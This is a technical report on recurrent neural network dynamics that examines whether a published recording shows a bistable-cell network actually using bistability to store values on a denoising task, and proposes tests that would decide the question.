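# Probing the internal dynamics of recurrent neural networks to test whether a hypothesised mechanism is used

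## Recurrent networks, their internal variables and what it means to use a mechanism

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. The elements may be characters of a text, slices of an audio signal or readings from a sensor. Engineers used RNNs for speech recognition and translation in the 2010s, and neuroscientists still use them to model how groups of neurons act together during a task, according to *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025).

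A recurrent network can carry information from the start of a sequence to the end only through its state. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this. For example, some components of the state might settle at either of two values, or a gate might shield a value from later input. Researchers usually check for a mechanism by running a trained network, recording its internal variables and comparing them with what the mechanism predicts. A match is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether the network's behaviour depends on the mechanism.

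### The update rules

The simple RNN computes its new state from the current input and the old state:

$$h_t = \tanh(U x_t + W h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $U$ and $W$ are matrices of learned weights (constant bias terms are omitted here and below). The function tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1. A unit is one component of the state vector and has its own value at every step. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) points out that this rule replaces the whole content of every unit at every step. A value persists only if the weights rebuild it each time.

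The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell $c_t$, and gates that control it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input and the state, and that scales how much of something passes through:

$$f_t = \sigma(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t-1}), \quad i_t = \sigma(U_i x_t + W_i h_{t-1}), \quad o_t = \sigma(U_o x_t + W_o h_{t-1})$$

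$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(U_c x_t + W_c h_{t-1}), \quad c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \quad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function σ maps its argument into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplication component by component. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old cell value, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$, and the output gate $o_t$ scales how much of the cell value is passed to the rest of the network. The name "forget gate" is misleading, since a forget gate near 1 means that the cell keeps its value. Because each unit has its own gates, one unit can hold its value (forget gate near 1, input gate near 0) while its neighbour takes on a new one, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The first LSTM had no forget gate, and later researchers added it. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) reports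 that on five tasks an LSTM with only that gate did better than one with all three.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a slimmer design with two gates and no separate cell. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, gave it in this form:

$$r_t = \sigma(U_r x_t + W_r h_{t-1}), \quad z_t = \sigma(U_z x_t + W_z h_{t-1})$$

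$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(U_h x_t + W_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1})), \quad h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

When the reset gate $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ depends almost entirely on the current input. The update gate $z_t$ sets the shares of the old state and the candidate in the new state. These shares always add up to one, so a GRU, unlike an LSTM, cannot keep an old value in full while adding a new one in full.

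Six months later Chung and colleagues, three of whom belonged to the first group, published the GRU with the two shares in the last equation swapped: $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$. Both versions are in use. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) uses the swapped form, while the *GRU* in PyTorch, a widely used software library, applies the update gate to the old state. In a forum thread titled *Possible typo in the documentation for GRU*, a PyTorch user took the library's equation for a mistake because it disagreed with the December paper. Swapping the shares doesn't change what a GRU can compute, but it reverses the interpretation of a recording. An average update gate of 0.95 means that the network keeps nearly all of its old state under the original convention, but replaces nearly all of it under the swapped one.

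Papers use different letters for the gate value that multiplies a unit's old state, so this report calls it the retention factor. It is $f_t$ in the LSTM, $z_t$ in the first version of the GRU and $1 - z_t$ in the swapped version. If nothing new enters, a unit with a constant retention factor of 0.9 has 0.003 per cent of its original value left after 100 steps. With a factor of 0.99 it has 37 per cent left, and with 0.999 it has 90 per cent. Yet factors of 0.99 and 0.999 are hard to tell apart on a plot with an axis from 0 to 1.

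### Fixed points and stability

Gates are one way to hold a value. Another relies on where the state settles when the input stops changing, and is described using terms from dynamical systems theory. Under a constant input $u$, the update rule $f$ sends each state to a definite next state. A fixed point is a state $x^*$ that the rule sends to itself, written $x^* = f(x^*, u)$ in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021). An attractor is a fixed point, or a set of states, to which nearby states converge, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up there.

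A single unit that feeds back on itself is enough to show how this works:

$$x_t = \tanh(w\,x_{t-1} + u)$$

With a self-weight of $w = 0.5$ and no input, a state of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05, then 0.025, and continues towards 0. Every other starting state also approaches 0. With $w = 2$, the same state of 0.1 grows through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 before settling at 0.9575. A state that starts at −0.1 settles at −0.9575. Zero is still a fixed point, but any small perturbation moves the state away from it.

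The two cases differ because of the slope of the update map at each fixed point. Each step multiplies a small displacement from the fixed point by roughly that slope, so the point is stable when the slope's absolute value is below 1. For this unit the slope is $w(1 - x^{*2})$. With $w = 0.5$, it is 0.5 at zero, so zero is stable. With $w = 2$, it is 2 at zero, which is unstable, and 0.17 at ±0.9575, which are both stable. A unit with one stable fixed point under a given constant input is monostable, one with two is bistable, and a system with several is multistable. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (Yamanaka, Amari and Shinomoto, 2015) applies the same slope test to the average activity of a whole network.

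Whether a tanh unit is bistable depends on its input as well as its self-weight. Knorozova and Ronca (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity*, prove that a tanh unit with a self-weight between 0 and 1 has exactly one fixed point for any constant input, and that with a self-weight above 1 it has one, two or three, depending on the input. For $w = 2$, the unit has two stable states with an unstable one between them when the input's magnitude is below about 0.533, and only one stable state when it is above. During a real sequence the input changes at every step, so calling the unit bistable at a given step describes where it would settle if the input stayed at its current value.

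That threshold also makes the unit a memory. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that such a unit can store one bit in the sign of its state. An input changes the sign only if it is larger than the threshold and lasts long enough. With $w = 2$ and the state at −0.9575, an input of 1 for two steps raises the state to −0.42, and it falls back once the input ends. A third step of input carries the state past zero, and it then climbs to the other stable state without further input.

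This stability also makes the unit harder to train. Gradient descent, the standard training method, depends on measuring how an early input affected a late output, and near a stable state that influence is multiplied by the slope at every step. With a slope of 0.17, only about two parts in a hundred million remain after ten steps. The same shrinkage that makes the unit resist noise therefore leaves little signal for training it to store the right input. Bengio and colleagues trained a single unit to latch one bit from the first three inputs of a sequence, and found it extremely difficult to train successfully on long sequences.

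Information held in the choice between stable states is persistent memory: it lasts until some input overwrites it. A monostable unit can hold information too, for as long as its state is still on the way back to its one resting place. That is fading memory, and it can fade slowly. A retention factor $r$ added to the one-unit map gives

$$x_t = r\,x_{t-1} + (1 - r)\tanh(w\,x_{t-1} + u)$$

For any $r$ below 1 this map has the same fixed points as before, so the retention factor changes how fast the unit moves but not how many states it can settle in. With $w = 0.5$ and $r = 0.99$ the unit is monostable, but a small state takes about 138 steps to lose half its size, so over a sequence of 50 steps it would be easy to mistake for a persistent store. The bistable recurrent cell in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) has this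 form, but at every step the network computes both $r$ and the factor that replaces $w$.

In a full network, each unit's next value can depend on all the others, so a table of slopes (the Jacobian matrix) replaces the single slope. A fixed point is stable when all the eigenvalues of that matrix, its stretching factors along particular directions, are below 1 in size. The stable states are states of the whole network, and no single unit needs to be bistable. *Opening the black box* (2013) describes a method for locating a trained network's fixed points, along with "slow points" where the state barely moves, and studying the dynamics close to them. One of its test cases was a network trained to hold three independent bits.

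### What a recording contains

A state variable is any internal quantity with a value for each unit at each step, such as a hidden value, a cell value or a gate value. Recording one over a sequence produces an array indexed by step, layer and unit. Most of these networks stack several recurrent layers, each taking the states of the layer below as its input. A network with four layers of 100 units, run for 400 steps, yields 160,000 numbers per variable, and a GRU has at least three variables worth recording (the hidden value and the two gates). Standard software returns only some of these numbers. PyTorch's GRU, for example, returns the last layer's hidden states at every step, but only the final state of each layer below it, and no gate values. Researchers who want the full array must write code to recompute the rest.

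Studies summarise these variables because 160,000 numbers are too many to read. One common summary is the fraction of units in a layer that are past some threshold at each step, such as the fraction that are bistable. If that fraction stays at 30 per cent, it may come from the same units throughout or from different units at each step, and only the first would be suitable for storing information. The mean of a variable over a layer loses more information. A mean retention factor of 0.5 fits a layer in which every unit halves its state at each step, but also one in which half the units keep everything and half keep nothing. Averages can also hide instability. Yamanaka and colleagues found random networks whose average activity was stable even though a flip of one neuron spread to others.

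Another reduction summarises each unit separately over time. Karpathy and colleagues count a gate as saturated when its value is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and compute the fraction of time steps that each gate spends in each of these ranges. This identifies units that hold their values for long stretches, but not when they do so.

Timing matters most when the hypothesis concerns a relevant input, one that the network must remember or act on to do its task. The natural way to summarise many recordings is then to align them at the moment such an input arrives and average the steps around it. Effects of the input add up, while unrelated variation tends to cancel. The average must also be compared with one for irrelevant inputs, because a gate may jump at any input. A looser version of this idea appears in *Investigating gated recurrent neural networks for speech synthesis* (2016), which reports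 that the forget-gate values of a speech-generating LSTM corresponded closely to the boundaries between speech sounds.

### Available, present, used

It helps to keep apart three claims about a mechanism, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the mechanism is available, meaning that the architecture permits it. A mathematical argument or an example with hand-set weights can establish this. Knorozova and Ronca show that bistability is available to any tanh unit whose self-weight can exceed 1. Karpathy and colleagues remark that it is a simple exercise to write down weights that let an LSTM track whether text is inside quotation marks, but that training might still never find them. In the one-bit experiments of 1994, training mostly failed to find weights that implemented the available mechanism.

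A mechanism is present if it occurs while the trained network runs on its task. A recording is the right evidence for this, provided it shows what the mechanism requires and not just something compatible with it. Persistent memory requires different inputs to leave the state in different basins of attraction, so a stable state that no input leads to stores nothing. Lambrechts and colleagues accordingly define an attractor as reachable only if an actual input sequence brings the state into its basin, and a network as multistable, for a given set of sequences, only if those sequences reach more than one attractor.

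The strongest claim is that the network uses the mechanism, meaning that the network's behaviour depends on it. A recording cannot establish this alone, because a unit may track a quotation while the rest of the network gets the same information elsewhere or does not use it. The evidence has to come from changing something inside the network and observing the output. Ablation removes a unit or component, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures the change in behaviour. An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the value it takes on a different input. If the output changes to the correct one for that other input, the replaced value was carrying the information.

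In this literature, "ablation" can also mean training a network from scratch without one of its components. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared eight LSTM variants, most of them with some component missing or altered, over 5,400 training runs. It found that the forget gate and the output activation function (the tanh applied to the cell before the output gate) were the most critical components. Because each variant learns without the missing part, it may find another way to do the task. The comparison therefore shows which components are worth including in a design, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular trained network, with all its gates in place, relies on a given gate to carry a given piece of information from one step to a much later one.

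## Bistable cells on a denoising task: the recording and what its authors concluded

Vecoven and colleagues designed a recurrent cell around bistability, trained networks of these cells on tasks that need long memory, and then recorded the internal variables of one network to find out whether it used bistability. They posted a preprint in June 2020 and published a revised article in *PLOS ONE* a year later. A single number per unit controls whether the unit can have two stable states, so a recording can seem to show directly whether the network uses the mechanism.

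### The cell and its feedback gain

The idea comes from neuroscience, where some neurons can rest at either of two voltages and switch between them after a brief input, which lets a single neuron hold information. The authors start from a model in which the neuron's internal current is $V - \alpha \tanh(V)$, where $V$ is the voltage and $\alpha$ is the strength of a positive feedback that depends on sodium and calcium channels. The neuron has one resting voltage when $\alpha$ is at most 1 and two when $\alpha$ is larger. Other neurons can change $\alpha$ while the neuron is active, a process called neuromodulation.

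The artificial version keeps the general shape of the GRU:

$$h_t = c_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - c_t) \odot \tanh(U x_t + a_t \odot h_{t-1})$$

Here $c_t$ is the retention factor (it has nothing to do with the LSTM's cell value, which has the same letter) and $a_t$ is the feedback gain, which plays the part of α. The network computes both afresh at every step:

$$a_t = 1 + \tanh(U_a x_t + w_a \odot h_{t-1}), \quad c_t = \sigma(U_c x_t + w_c \odot h_{t-1})$$

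The gain therefore lies between 0 and 2. The authors chose the upper limit for numerical stability and to give monostable and bistable behaviour half the range each. They argue that capping the gain loses little, because units with gains above 1.5 all behave similarly. With no input, the two stable states are at about ±0.50 for a gain of 1.1, ±0.86 for 1.5 and ±0.96 for 2.

An appendix proves that, with $a$ and $c$ held fixed, the cell is monostable when $a$ is below 1. When $a$ is above 1, the cell is bistable, but only for a finite range of inputs around zero. The proof uses the slope of the update at $h = 0$. With no input, that slope is $c + (1 - c)a$, a weighted average of 1 and $a$, so it falls on the same side of 1 as $a$ does for any $c$ below 1. As $a$ passes 1, the fixed point at zero becomes unstable and two stable ones split off on either side of it, in a pitchfork bifurcation.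 At $a = 1$, the slope test is inconclusive, but the state still returns slowly to zero, so the cell is monostable there too.

The authors also tried learning a constant $a$ and $c$ for each unit, and found that such networks could not represent enough.

The equations above define the bistable recurrent cell (BRC). Because $w_a$ and $w_c$ are vectors, a unit's gain and retention factor depend on its own past state and on the layer's input, but not on the other units in the layer. The second version, the recurrently neuromodulated cell (nBRC), has the same update for $h_t$ but full matrices in the other two equations:

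$$a_t = 1 + \tanh(U_a x_t + W_a h_{t-1}), \quad c_t = \sigma(U_c x_t + W_c h_{t-1})$$

In an nBRC layer, one unit can make its neighbour bistable or slow it down, but it cannot add its own value to the neighbour's candidate, as a GRU unit can through the matrix $W_h$. So the nBRC differs from the GRU in two ways at once: its gain can exceed 1, and its candidate has no connections between units.

The article presents bistability as something the GRU lacks, on the grounds that the GRU's reset gate corresponds to the gain and stays below 1. This claim is too strong, since the GRU also multiplies the gated state by $W_h$, and training can make those weights large. Vecoven (2021) retells the study in a doctoral thesis, *Introducing biological neuronal dynamics and neuromodulation in artificial neural networks*, but limits the claim to the values that $W_h$ has before training and grants that GRUs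 and LSTMs can in theory have attractors too. All these architectures can therefore be bistable, but the new cells can easily become so from the start of training.

### The denoising task

At each of 400 steps, the network receives two numbers. One is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The other is a flag, which is 1 at five randomly chosen steps and −1 at nearly all the rest. At the end, the network has to reproduce, in order, the five noise values that arrived with a flag of 1. In the article, the flag changes to 0 when recall begins and the network outputs one value at each of the last five steps, whereas in Vecoven and colleagues' preprint it had to output all five together at the last step.

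The parameter $N$ sets the length of a final stretch without relevant inputs. With $N = 200$, all five relevant inputs fall in the first half of the sequence, and the network must hold each for about 200 steps or more. With a small $N$, they can fall almost anywhere, so the network needs to hold some values for only a few steps and others for nearly 400.

The score is the mean squared error over the five values. A network that had learned nothing and always output 0 would score about 1. For the article, the authors trained networks with two layers of 128 units on 40,000 sequences, three times for each type of cell, and obtained these errors (mean ± standard deviation):

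| $N$ | BRC | nBRC | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.579 ± 0.033 | 0.016 ± 0.003 | 0.001 ± 0.000 | 0.655 ± 0.463 |
| 200 | 0.614 ± 0.119 | 0.071 ± 0.078 | 0.995 ± 0.003 | 0.996 ± 0.005 |

With the long final stretch, the GRU and the LSTM learned essentially nothing, while the nBRC recalled the values fairly well. The authors conclude that only bistable cells perform well in this setting. That holds for the nBRC but overstates the BRC's performance. A network that remembered only the sign of each value could reach an error of 0.36 by answering 0.8 or −0.8, and the BRC did worse than that in both rows. The BRC's memory depends most purely on single units, so much of the nBRC's success must come from letting the whole layer control each unit's gain and retention factor.

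Some results also varied widely between runs. Vecoven and colleagues report only minor variation, but the LSTM's 0.655 ± 0.463 is about what three runs would give if one had solved the task and two had failed. For the nBRC at $N = 200$, the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

The GRU had the lowest error of the four at $N = 5$, where the sequences were just as long and it still had to hold many values for hundreds of steps. Its collapse at $N = 200$ therefore looks like a failure to learn rather than an inability to hold a value for that long. Vecoven supports this with a simpler task, in which the network receives a sequence of noise and must output the first value in that sequence. When every sequence was 600 steps long, the GRU's error was 0.999 and the nBRC's was 0.009. When the length varied at random between 1 and 600, the GRU's error fell to 0.037, apparently because it could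 start by learning from the short sequences.

So the errors are good evidence that built-in bistability makes long memory easier to learn, but weaker evidence about what a trained network relies on, partly because bistability isn't the only way to do such tasks. The Legendre memory unit, a cell built to keep a compressed record of its recent input, had an error of 0.002 on the 600-step copying task, lower than the nBRC's, although it failed at denoising. The PyPI package *brc_pytorch*, an independent reimplementation of the two bistable cells, shows similar trends on the copying task. Its errors are higher, which its documentation attributes mostly to smaller datasets and a lack of tuning. The package also tests the cells on binary addition, but not on denoising.

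The preprint's error table is not comparable with the article's because it covers $N = 0$ and $N = 200$, for networks with four layers of 100 units and the earlier form of the task. In the preprint, Vecoven and colleagues remark that both the GRU and the LSTM do very well at $N = 0$. In the article, the LSTM mostly failed at $N = 5$, the nearest setting.

### What the authors recorded

For the recording, Vecoven and colleagues trained a separate network with four layers of 100 units, which they report performed about as well as those in the error table. They ran it on one randomly chosen denoising sequence. At every step they computed each layer's mean retention factor and its share of units with a gain above 1, which they count as bistable. These summaries reduce 320,000 values to 3,200. The figure doesn't show the hidden state $h$, where any remembered values would have to be.

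In the thesis's copy of the figure, the relevant inputs arrive at steps 30, 100, 246, 300 and 376. The layers are numbered 0 to 3, with 3 furthest from the input. The axis for the bistable share is marked from 0.4 to 0.7, and the axis for the mean retention factor from 0.1 to 0.7.

The bistable share tends to rise in layers 2 and 3 as the relevant inputs arrive. The authors suggest that the network makes more units bistable because it has more to store. That may be right, but many units seem to have counted as bistable before there was anything to remember. A unit's gain exceeds 1 whenever the quantity inside the tanh is positive, which with random weights would be true of about half the units in a layer. Judging by the axis, the share stays within perhaps 20 percentage points of that half. The number of relevant inputs received so far can also only grow during a sequence, so a slow drift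 unrelated to storage would produce a rising curve too. Runs with the flags at other steps, or with no flags, could separate the two explanations.

Over the same sequence, the mean retention factor tends to rise in layer 3, which makes the layer less sensitive to new inputs. This is consistent with the network preserving stored information, but the memory could be either fading or persistent. For example, a unit with a retention factor of 0.7, the top mark on the figure's axis, and a gain of 0.99 would count as monostable by the authors' definition. With no further input, a small state in that unit would take about 230 steps to halve. A value could therefore last through much of a 400-step sequence without any unit having two stable states.

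The clearest effect is a sharp drop in the mean retention factor at each relevant input. According to the caption, the five steps can be identified from the curves alone. The network briefly replaces much of its old state, and the authors take this to be how it stores the new value. This observation is more convincing than the two slow trends because the sequence contains hundreds of steps with irrelevant inputs for comparison. However, it concerns how the network takes in a value, not how it keeps it afterwards. The flag is part of the input, and a GRU could learn to open its update gate in response to it in the same way.

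Vecoven and colleagues conclude from these observations that "bistability is heavily used by the neural network", and Vecoven adds "as expected". The theorem establishes that the mechanism is available, and the recording shows that gains above 1 are common while the network runs. But showing that the network uses the mechanism would have required changing something in the trained network, and they ablated nothing. One test would be to cap every gain at 1 after the last relevant input and see whether the recalled values deteriorate. Another would be to train an nBRC whose gain can never exceed 1. The comparison with the GRU can't replace that second test, because the GRU also has the connections between units that the nBRC lacks.

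The network must recall real numbers, but a bistable unit's choice between two stable states stores only one bit. Vecoven notes that a network relying on stable states alone can output only a finite number of values, and that continuous quantities also need states that are still moving. For this task the limit is not severe. Three two-state units can distinguish eight levels, and rounding each value to the best eight levels would leave an error of 0.035, half the nBRC's error at $N = 200$. Fifteen units could therefore hold all five values in principle. A network that stored them this way would tend to produce outputs clustered around certain levels, which would be easy to check.

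### Doubts about which network it was

The preprint labels the recorded network a BRC and the article labels it an nBRC, but the two describe the recording in nearly the same words. The article's caption also gives $N = 0$, although the article defines $N$ as at least 5. A value of 0 belongs to the preprint's form of the task, and the recorded network's four layers of 100 units match the size of the preprint's networks. Perhaps Vecoven and colleagues reused the recording and corrected or changed the label, or perhaps they repeated it with the other cell and kept the old caption. The instructions they released with their code don't show which happened, because they list one script for each benchmark and none for the recording.

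The label affects what the curves mean. In a BRC layer, only a unit's own state or the layer's input can keep its gain above 1. In an nBRC layer, any other unit can too, so a growing bistable share might be a response to information stored elsewhere in the layer. The label also affects the estimate of how well the recorded network did the task. If its error was similar to those in the article's table, it was below 0.1 for an nBRC, or around 0.6 for a BRC, which would have forgotten most of what it was meant to recall.

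The choice of $N = 0$ is also unfortunate because an ordinary GRU does very well in that setting too, so good performance there doesn't show that a network needs built-in bistability. (A GRU that succeeds may have acquired stable states of its own during training. *Shaping the Dynamics of Recurrent Neural Networks for Neuro-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (De Geeter, 2026) describes the same group's later work on measuring this.) The recorded sequence was still demanding, because the network had to hold the value from step 30 for about 370 steps. But the last relevant input came at step 376, so the network held all five values with nothing new to store for only about 24 steps. With $N = 200$, the one setting in which the GRU and the LSTM failed, that period would have lasted half the sequence. If the bistable share had stayed high throughout it, slow drift and responses to the flags would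 have been much less plausible explanations.

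## Does a feedback gain above one show that a unit is storing something?

Vecoven and colleagues count a unit as bistable at every step where its feedback gain is above 1, and much of their case that the network uses bistability rests on this count. But a gain above 1 does not by itself show that the unit is storing a value. For that, the unit must have two stable states under the input it is actually receiving, a value from the task must decide which one it settles in, and the network's answer must depend on which one that is. The calculations below test these conditions on small examples, and were done for this reference except where a source is named.

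### The range of inputs that leaves two stable states

The theorem in the article promises two stable states only for a finite range of inputs, but the count ignores the input. The range is easy to work out. Let $u$ be everything inside the tanh apart from the feedback. At a fixed point the retention factor drops out, leaving $h = \tanh(u + a h)$, which rearranges to

$$u = \operatorname{artanh}(h) - a h$$

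When $a$ is above 1, the right-hand side rises, falls and rises again as $h$ goes from −1 to 1. Any $u$ between the two turning points therefore has three solutions, and the outer two are stable. The turning points are where the slope $1/(1 - h^2) - a$ is zero, at $h = \pm s$ with $s = \sqrt{1 - 1/a}$. So the unit has two stable states only while

$$|u| < a s - \operatorname{artanh}(s)$$

The limit is 0.02 for a gain of 1.1, 0.21 for 1.5 and 0.46 for 1.9. As the gain $a$ approaches 1, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $(a - 1)^{3/2}$. Bengio and colleagues had already noted that a larger self-weight lets a unit withstand larger inputs.

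A published simulation shows how misleading the gain can be when the input is ignored. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, study how many different stable trajectories a network can follow under the same input sequence. One of their examples is a single tanh unit with a gain of 1.01 and a limit of about 0.0007, which agrees with the formula above. They drove the unit with random inputs from ten starting states. With inputs of at most 0.0006, the runs settled into two separate trajectories. With inputs of up to 0.01, all ten runs converged on one trajectory, which kept switching between the neighbourhoods of the two former stable states. They also converged on one trajectory with inputs of up to 0.05. Because the gain was 1.01 throughout, the unit would have counted as bistable at every step of all three simulations,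 even though the trajectory it settled into did not depend on its starting state in the two with larger inputs.

The inputs in the denoising task are large, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A first-layer unit with a gain of 1.5 that receives this noise through a weight of 0.5, and has no other input, has two stable states at only about 32 per cent of steps. The flag is −1 at nearly every step, so a flag weight of 0.3 is enough to keep the unit outside the range in which it has two stable states, unless a learned constant cancels it. Training may well have found weights that avoid both problems, but the published curves can't show this because they don't include the inputs.

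It would be just as wrong to call that first-layer unit monostable at the other 68 per cent of steps, because a brief excursion beyond the limit doesn't erase the state, and a high retention factor slows any switch. The approach of Ceni and colleagues avoids both mistakes by running the network twice on the same inputs from different states and checking whether the difference between the runs lasts.

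*Parallelizable memory recurrent units* (De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that developed the bistable cells, builds the input range into a new design, the bistable memory recurrent unit. The unit keeps its state while the size of its input is below a limit, and otherwise takes a new state from the sign of the input. The network recomputes the limit at each step. Because the outcome depends on both the input's size and the limit, a recording of the limit alone would not show whether the unit kept its state or overwrote it.

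### The gain moves with the state

The theorem also holds the gain fixed, whereas in the real cell the gain depends on the state. De Geeter and colleagues write out the condition for a steady state with this dependence included. Without one constant that plays no part here, it is

$$h = \tanh\big(U x + [1 + \tanh(U_a x + w_a h + b_a)]\,h\big)$$

Their plots of the solutions set $w_a$ to zero, so the gain doesn't depend on the state. If instead $w_a = 2$ and $b_a = -0.3$, with no input, the equation has three solutions, at 0, about 0.15 and about 0.95. The slope of the right-hand side is 0.71 at the lowest solution and 0.22 at the highest, so both are stable, and the one between them is unstable. This unit can store a bit by resting at either 0 or about 0.95.

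The gain count misses this. The unit counts as monostable while it rests at 0, where its recorded gain is 0.71, but as bistable once it moves to 0.95, where its gain is 1.92. It could store a bit in both states, and the count changed only because the stored bit changed. The recorded gain of 1.92 would also suggest a second stable state near −0.95, but none exists there.

A unit can also be wrongly counted as bistable. With $w_a = 0.5$ and $b_a = -0.2$, a unit passing through a state of 0.5 has a gain of 1.05 and so counts as bistable, but it is moving towards 0, its only stable state.

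If the recorded network has many units like the first example, the rise in the share of bistable units could be a direct sign of storage, as units move from 0 to their upper state. That would support the paper's conclusion but not its explanation, because a network doesn't need extra bistable units for each new value. It can have them from the start and store a value by switching some of them, which would leave the share unchanged.

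A better count would come from solving the steady-state equation for each unit at each step, using the recorded inputs. In a BRC, each unit's equation can be solved separately. In an nBRC, each unit's gain depends on the whole layer, so all 100 equations would have to be solved together.

### A single resting state can last long enough

Even a correct count of stable states would not settle what holds the values, because a monostable unit can also hold one for the length of a sequence. Near zero and without input, each step multiplies the state by

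$$c + (1 - c)\,a = 1 - (1 - c)(1 - a)$$

With a retention factor of 0.99 and a gain of 0.9, a small state is multiplied by about 0.999 at each step, so the unit still has 67 per cent of its value after 400 steps. The retention factor alone would have left 1.8 per cent. Larger states decay somewhat faster because tanh flattens out, but a state of 0.5 still keeps about 58 per cent over the same period.

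Over a 400-step sequence, a unit with a feedback gain just below 1 behaves almost identically to one with a gain just above 1. With a retention factor of 0.99, a small state ends at 96 per cent of its original value if the gain is 0.99, and at 104 per cent if it is 1.01. The count of units with a gain above 1 includes the second unit but not the first, despite this small difference.

Fading memory could be accurate enough for the denoising task. Five units could each hold one of the five values. When its value arrives, a unit's retention factor and gain drop close to 0, so that it takes in the new value and discards its old state. Afterwards the retention factor stays at 0.99 and the gain at 0.9. The input weights are small enough for tanh to be nearly linear, and the output layer rescales what is left. With $N = 200$, the values are between about 200 and 400 steps old at recall and have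 faded by different amounts. This uneven fading alone would cause a mean squared error of 0.003. Noise that leaks in during the wait would raise the error to about 0.04, still below the 0.071 that Vecoven and colleagues report for the nBRC. With a retention factor of 0.999, the error would be below 0.001.

No unit in this design uses a second stable state to hold a value. To send each value to the right unit, the network would still have to keep track of how many have arrived. It might do this with bistable units or with another slowly fading quantity. The design would be hard to spot in the published curves. Five units with very high retention factors barely affect the mean of a layer of 100. If many other units also opened at the flag, the mean would drop sharply at each relevant input, as it does in the recording.

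Because such a solution exists, neither the long delay nor the reported accuracy rules out fading memory. Training may not have found it, however. A bistable solution might be easier to reach by gradient descent, which could be why the nBRC learned the task and the GRU did not.

### Real numbers in two-state units

Since a settled bistable unit stores only one bit, a network that relied on such units would have to spread each real number over several of them. Information theory sets a minimum for how many. To reproduce a normally distributed value of variance 1 with a mean squared error of $D$, a memory must hold at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/D)$ bits. Applied to the reported errors, this gives:

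| Cell and setting | Error | Bits per value, at least | Two-state units for five values, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| nBRC, $N = 5$ | 0.016 | 2.98 | 15 |
| nBRC, $N = 200$ | 0.071 | 1.91 | 10 |
| BRC, $N = 200$ | 0.614 | 0.35 | 2 |

To reach these minimums, a network would have to encode all five values jointly and very efficiently. Rounding each value separately takes more units. For the nBRC at $N = 5$, it takes four per value, or 20 in total. Keeping track of how many values have arrived adds about three. The networks in the benchmark had 256 units and the recorded one had 400, so they had ample room for any of these codes.

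Training can also find such codes. De Geeter and colleagues gave networks of their two-valued units a flagged real number at the first step, followed by noise, and trained them to output the number at the end. The units had no fading memory that they could use instead. With two layers of 256 units, the error after 300 steps rounded to 0.00.

A network needs very little memory to reach the BRC's error of 0.614. One that recalled only the signs of three of the five values would have an error of about 0.62. Vecoven and colleagues label the recorded network an nBRC in the article, so the first two rows are the better guide to it.

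Two-state storage should be visible in the hidden values, which the published figure does not show. A storage unit's values, recorded late in many sequences, should form two clusters with a gap between them. With a steady gain of 1.5 and little input, for instance, the clusters would lie near 0.86 and −0.86. If a unit instead holds a fading value, its hidden values would spread continuously and vary smoothly with its input number. Hidden values are a better test than outputs because a network that uses many units for each value could produce output levels too close together to tell apart.

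Lambrechts and colleagues found that preparing networks to have many reachable stable states before training improved their long-term memory but sometimes made them less precise. They attribute the loss of precision to poorer transient dynamics, meaning the movement of the state before it settles. An nBRC may likewise combine the two, keeping a rough version of each value in its stable states and the finer detail in states that are still moving.

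### Noticing the flag and storing the value

The sharp drop in the mean retention factor at each relevant input may be only a response to the flag. A flag weight of −0.85 can lower a unit's retention factor from 0.70 to 0.30 when the flag goes from −1 to 1, with no contribution from the unit's state. The drop would occur whether the unit kept the accompanying number for 300 steps or lost it within three.

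Evidence of storage must depend on the value itself. Suppose two sequences are identical except that the first relevant input is 1.2 in one and −0.7 in the other. The flag produces the same direct response in both, so any difference between their internal states must come from the number. If the difference persists until recall, the network has stored something about that number, and the units where it persists may be the ones storing it. Likewise, if the gains differ between the two sequences long after the input, they depend on what the network has stored.

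### What remains of the authors' case

The authors' reading is still plausible. In a BRC or nBRC unit with no input, a stable state away from zero can exist only if the gain at that state is above 1, and such gains are common in the recording. The nBRC's success on long delays and the two slow trends in the recording also fit this reading. Lambrechts and colleagues later found that other kinds of network began to learn long-memory tasks as their number of stable states grew, which makes it more likely that training favours stable states in the nBRC too.

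We can therefore reasonably expect that some units in the recorded network had two stable states for at least part of the sequence. The recording is much weaker evidence that those states held the five values. The count would need to have tracked the stored values themselves to support that claim, and one sequence cannot show whether it did.

### Experiments that would decide

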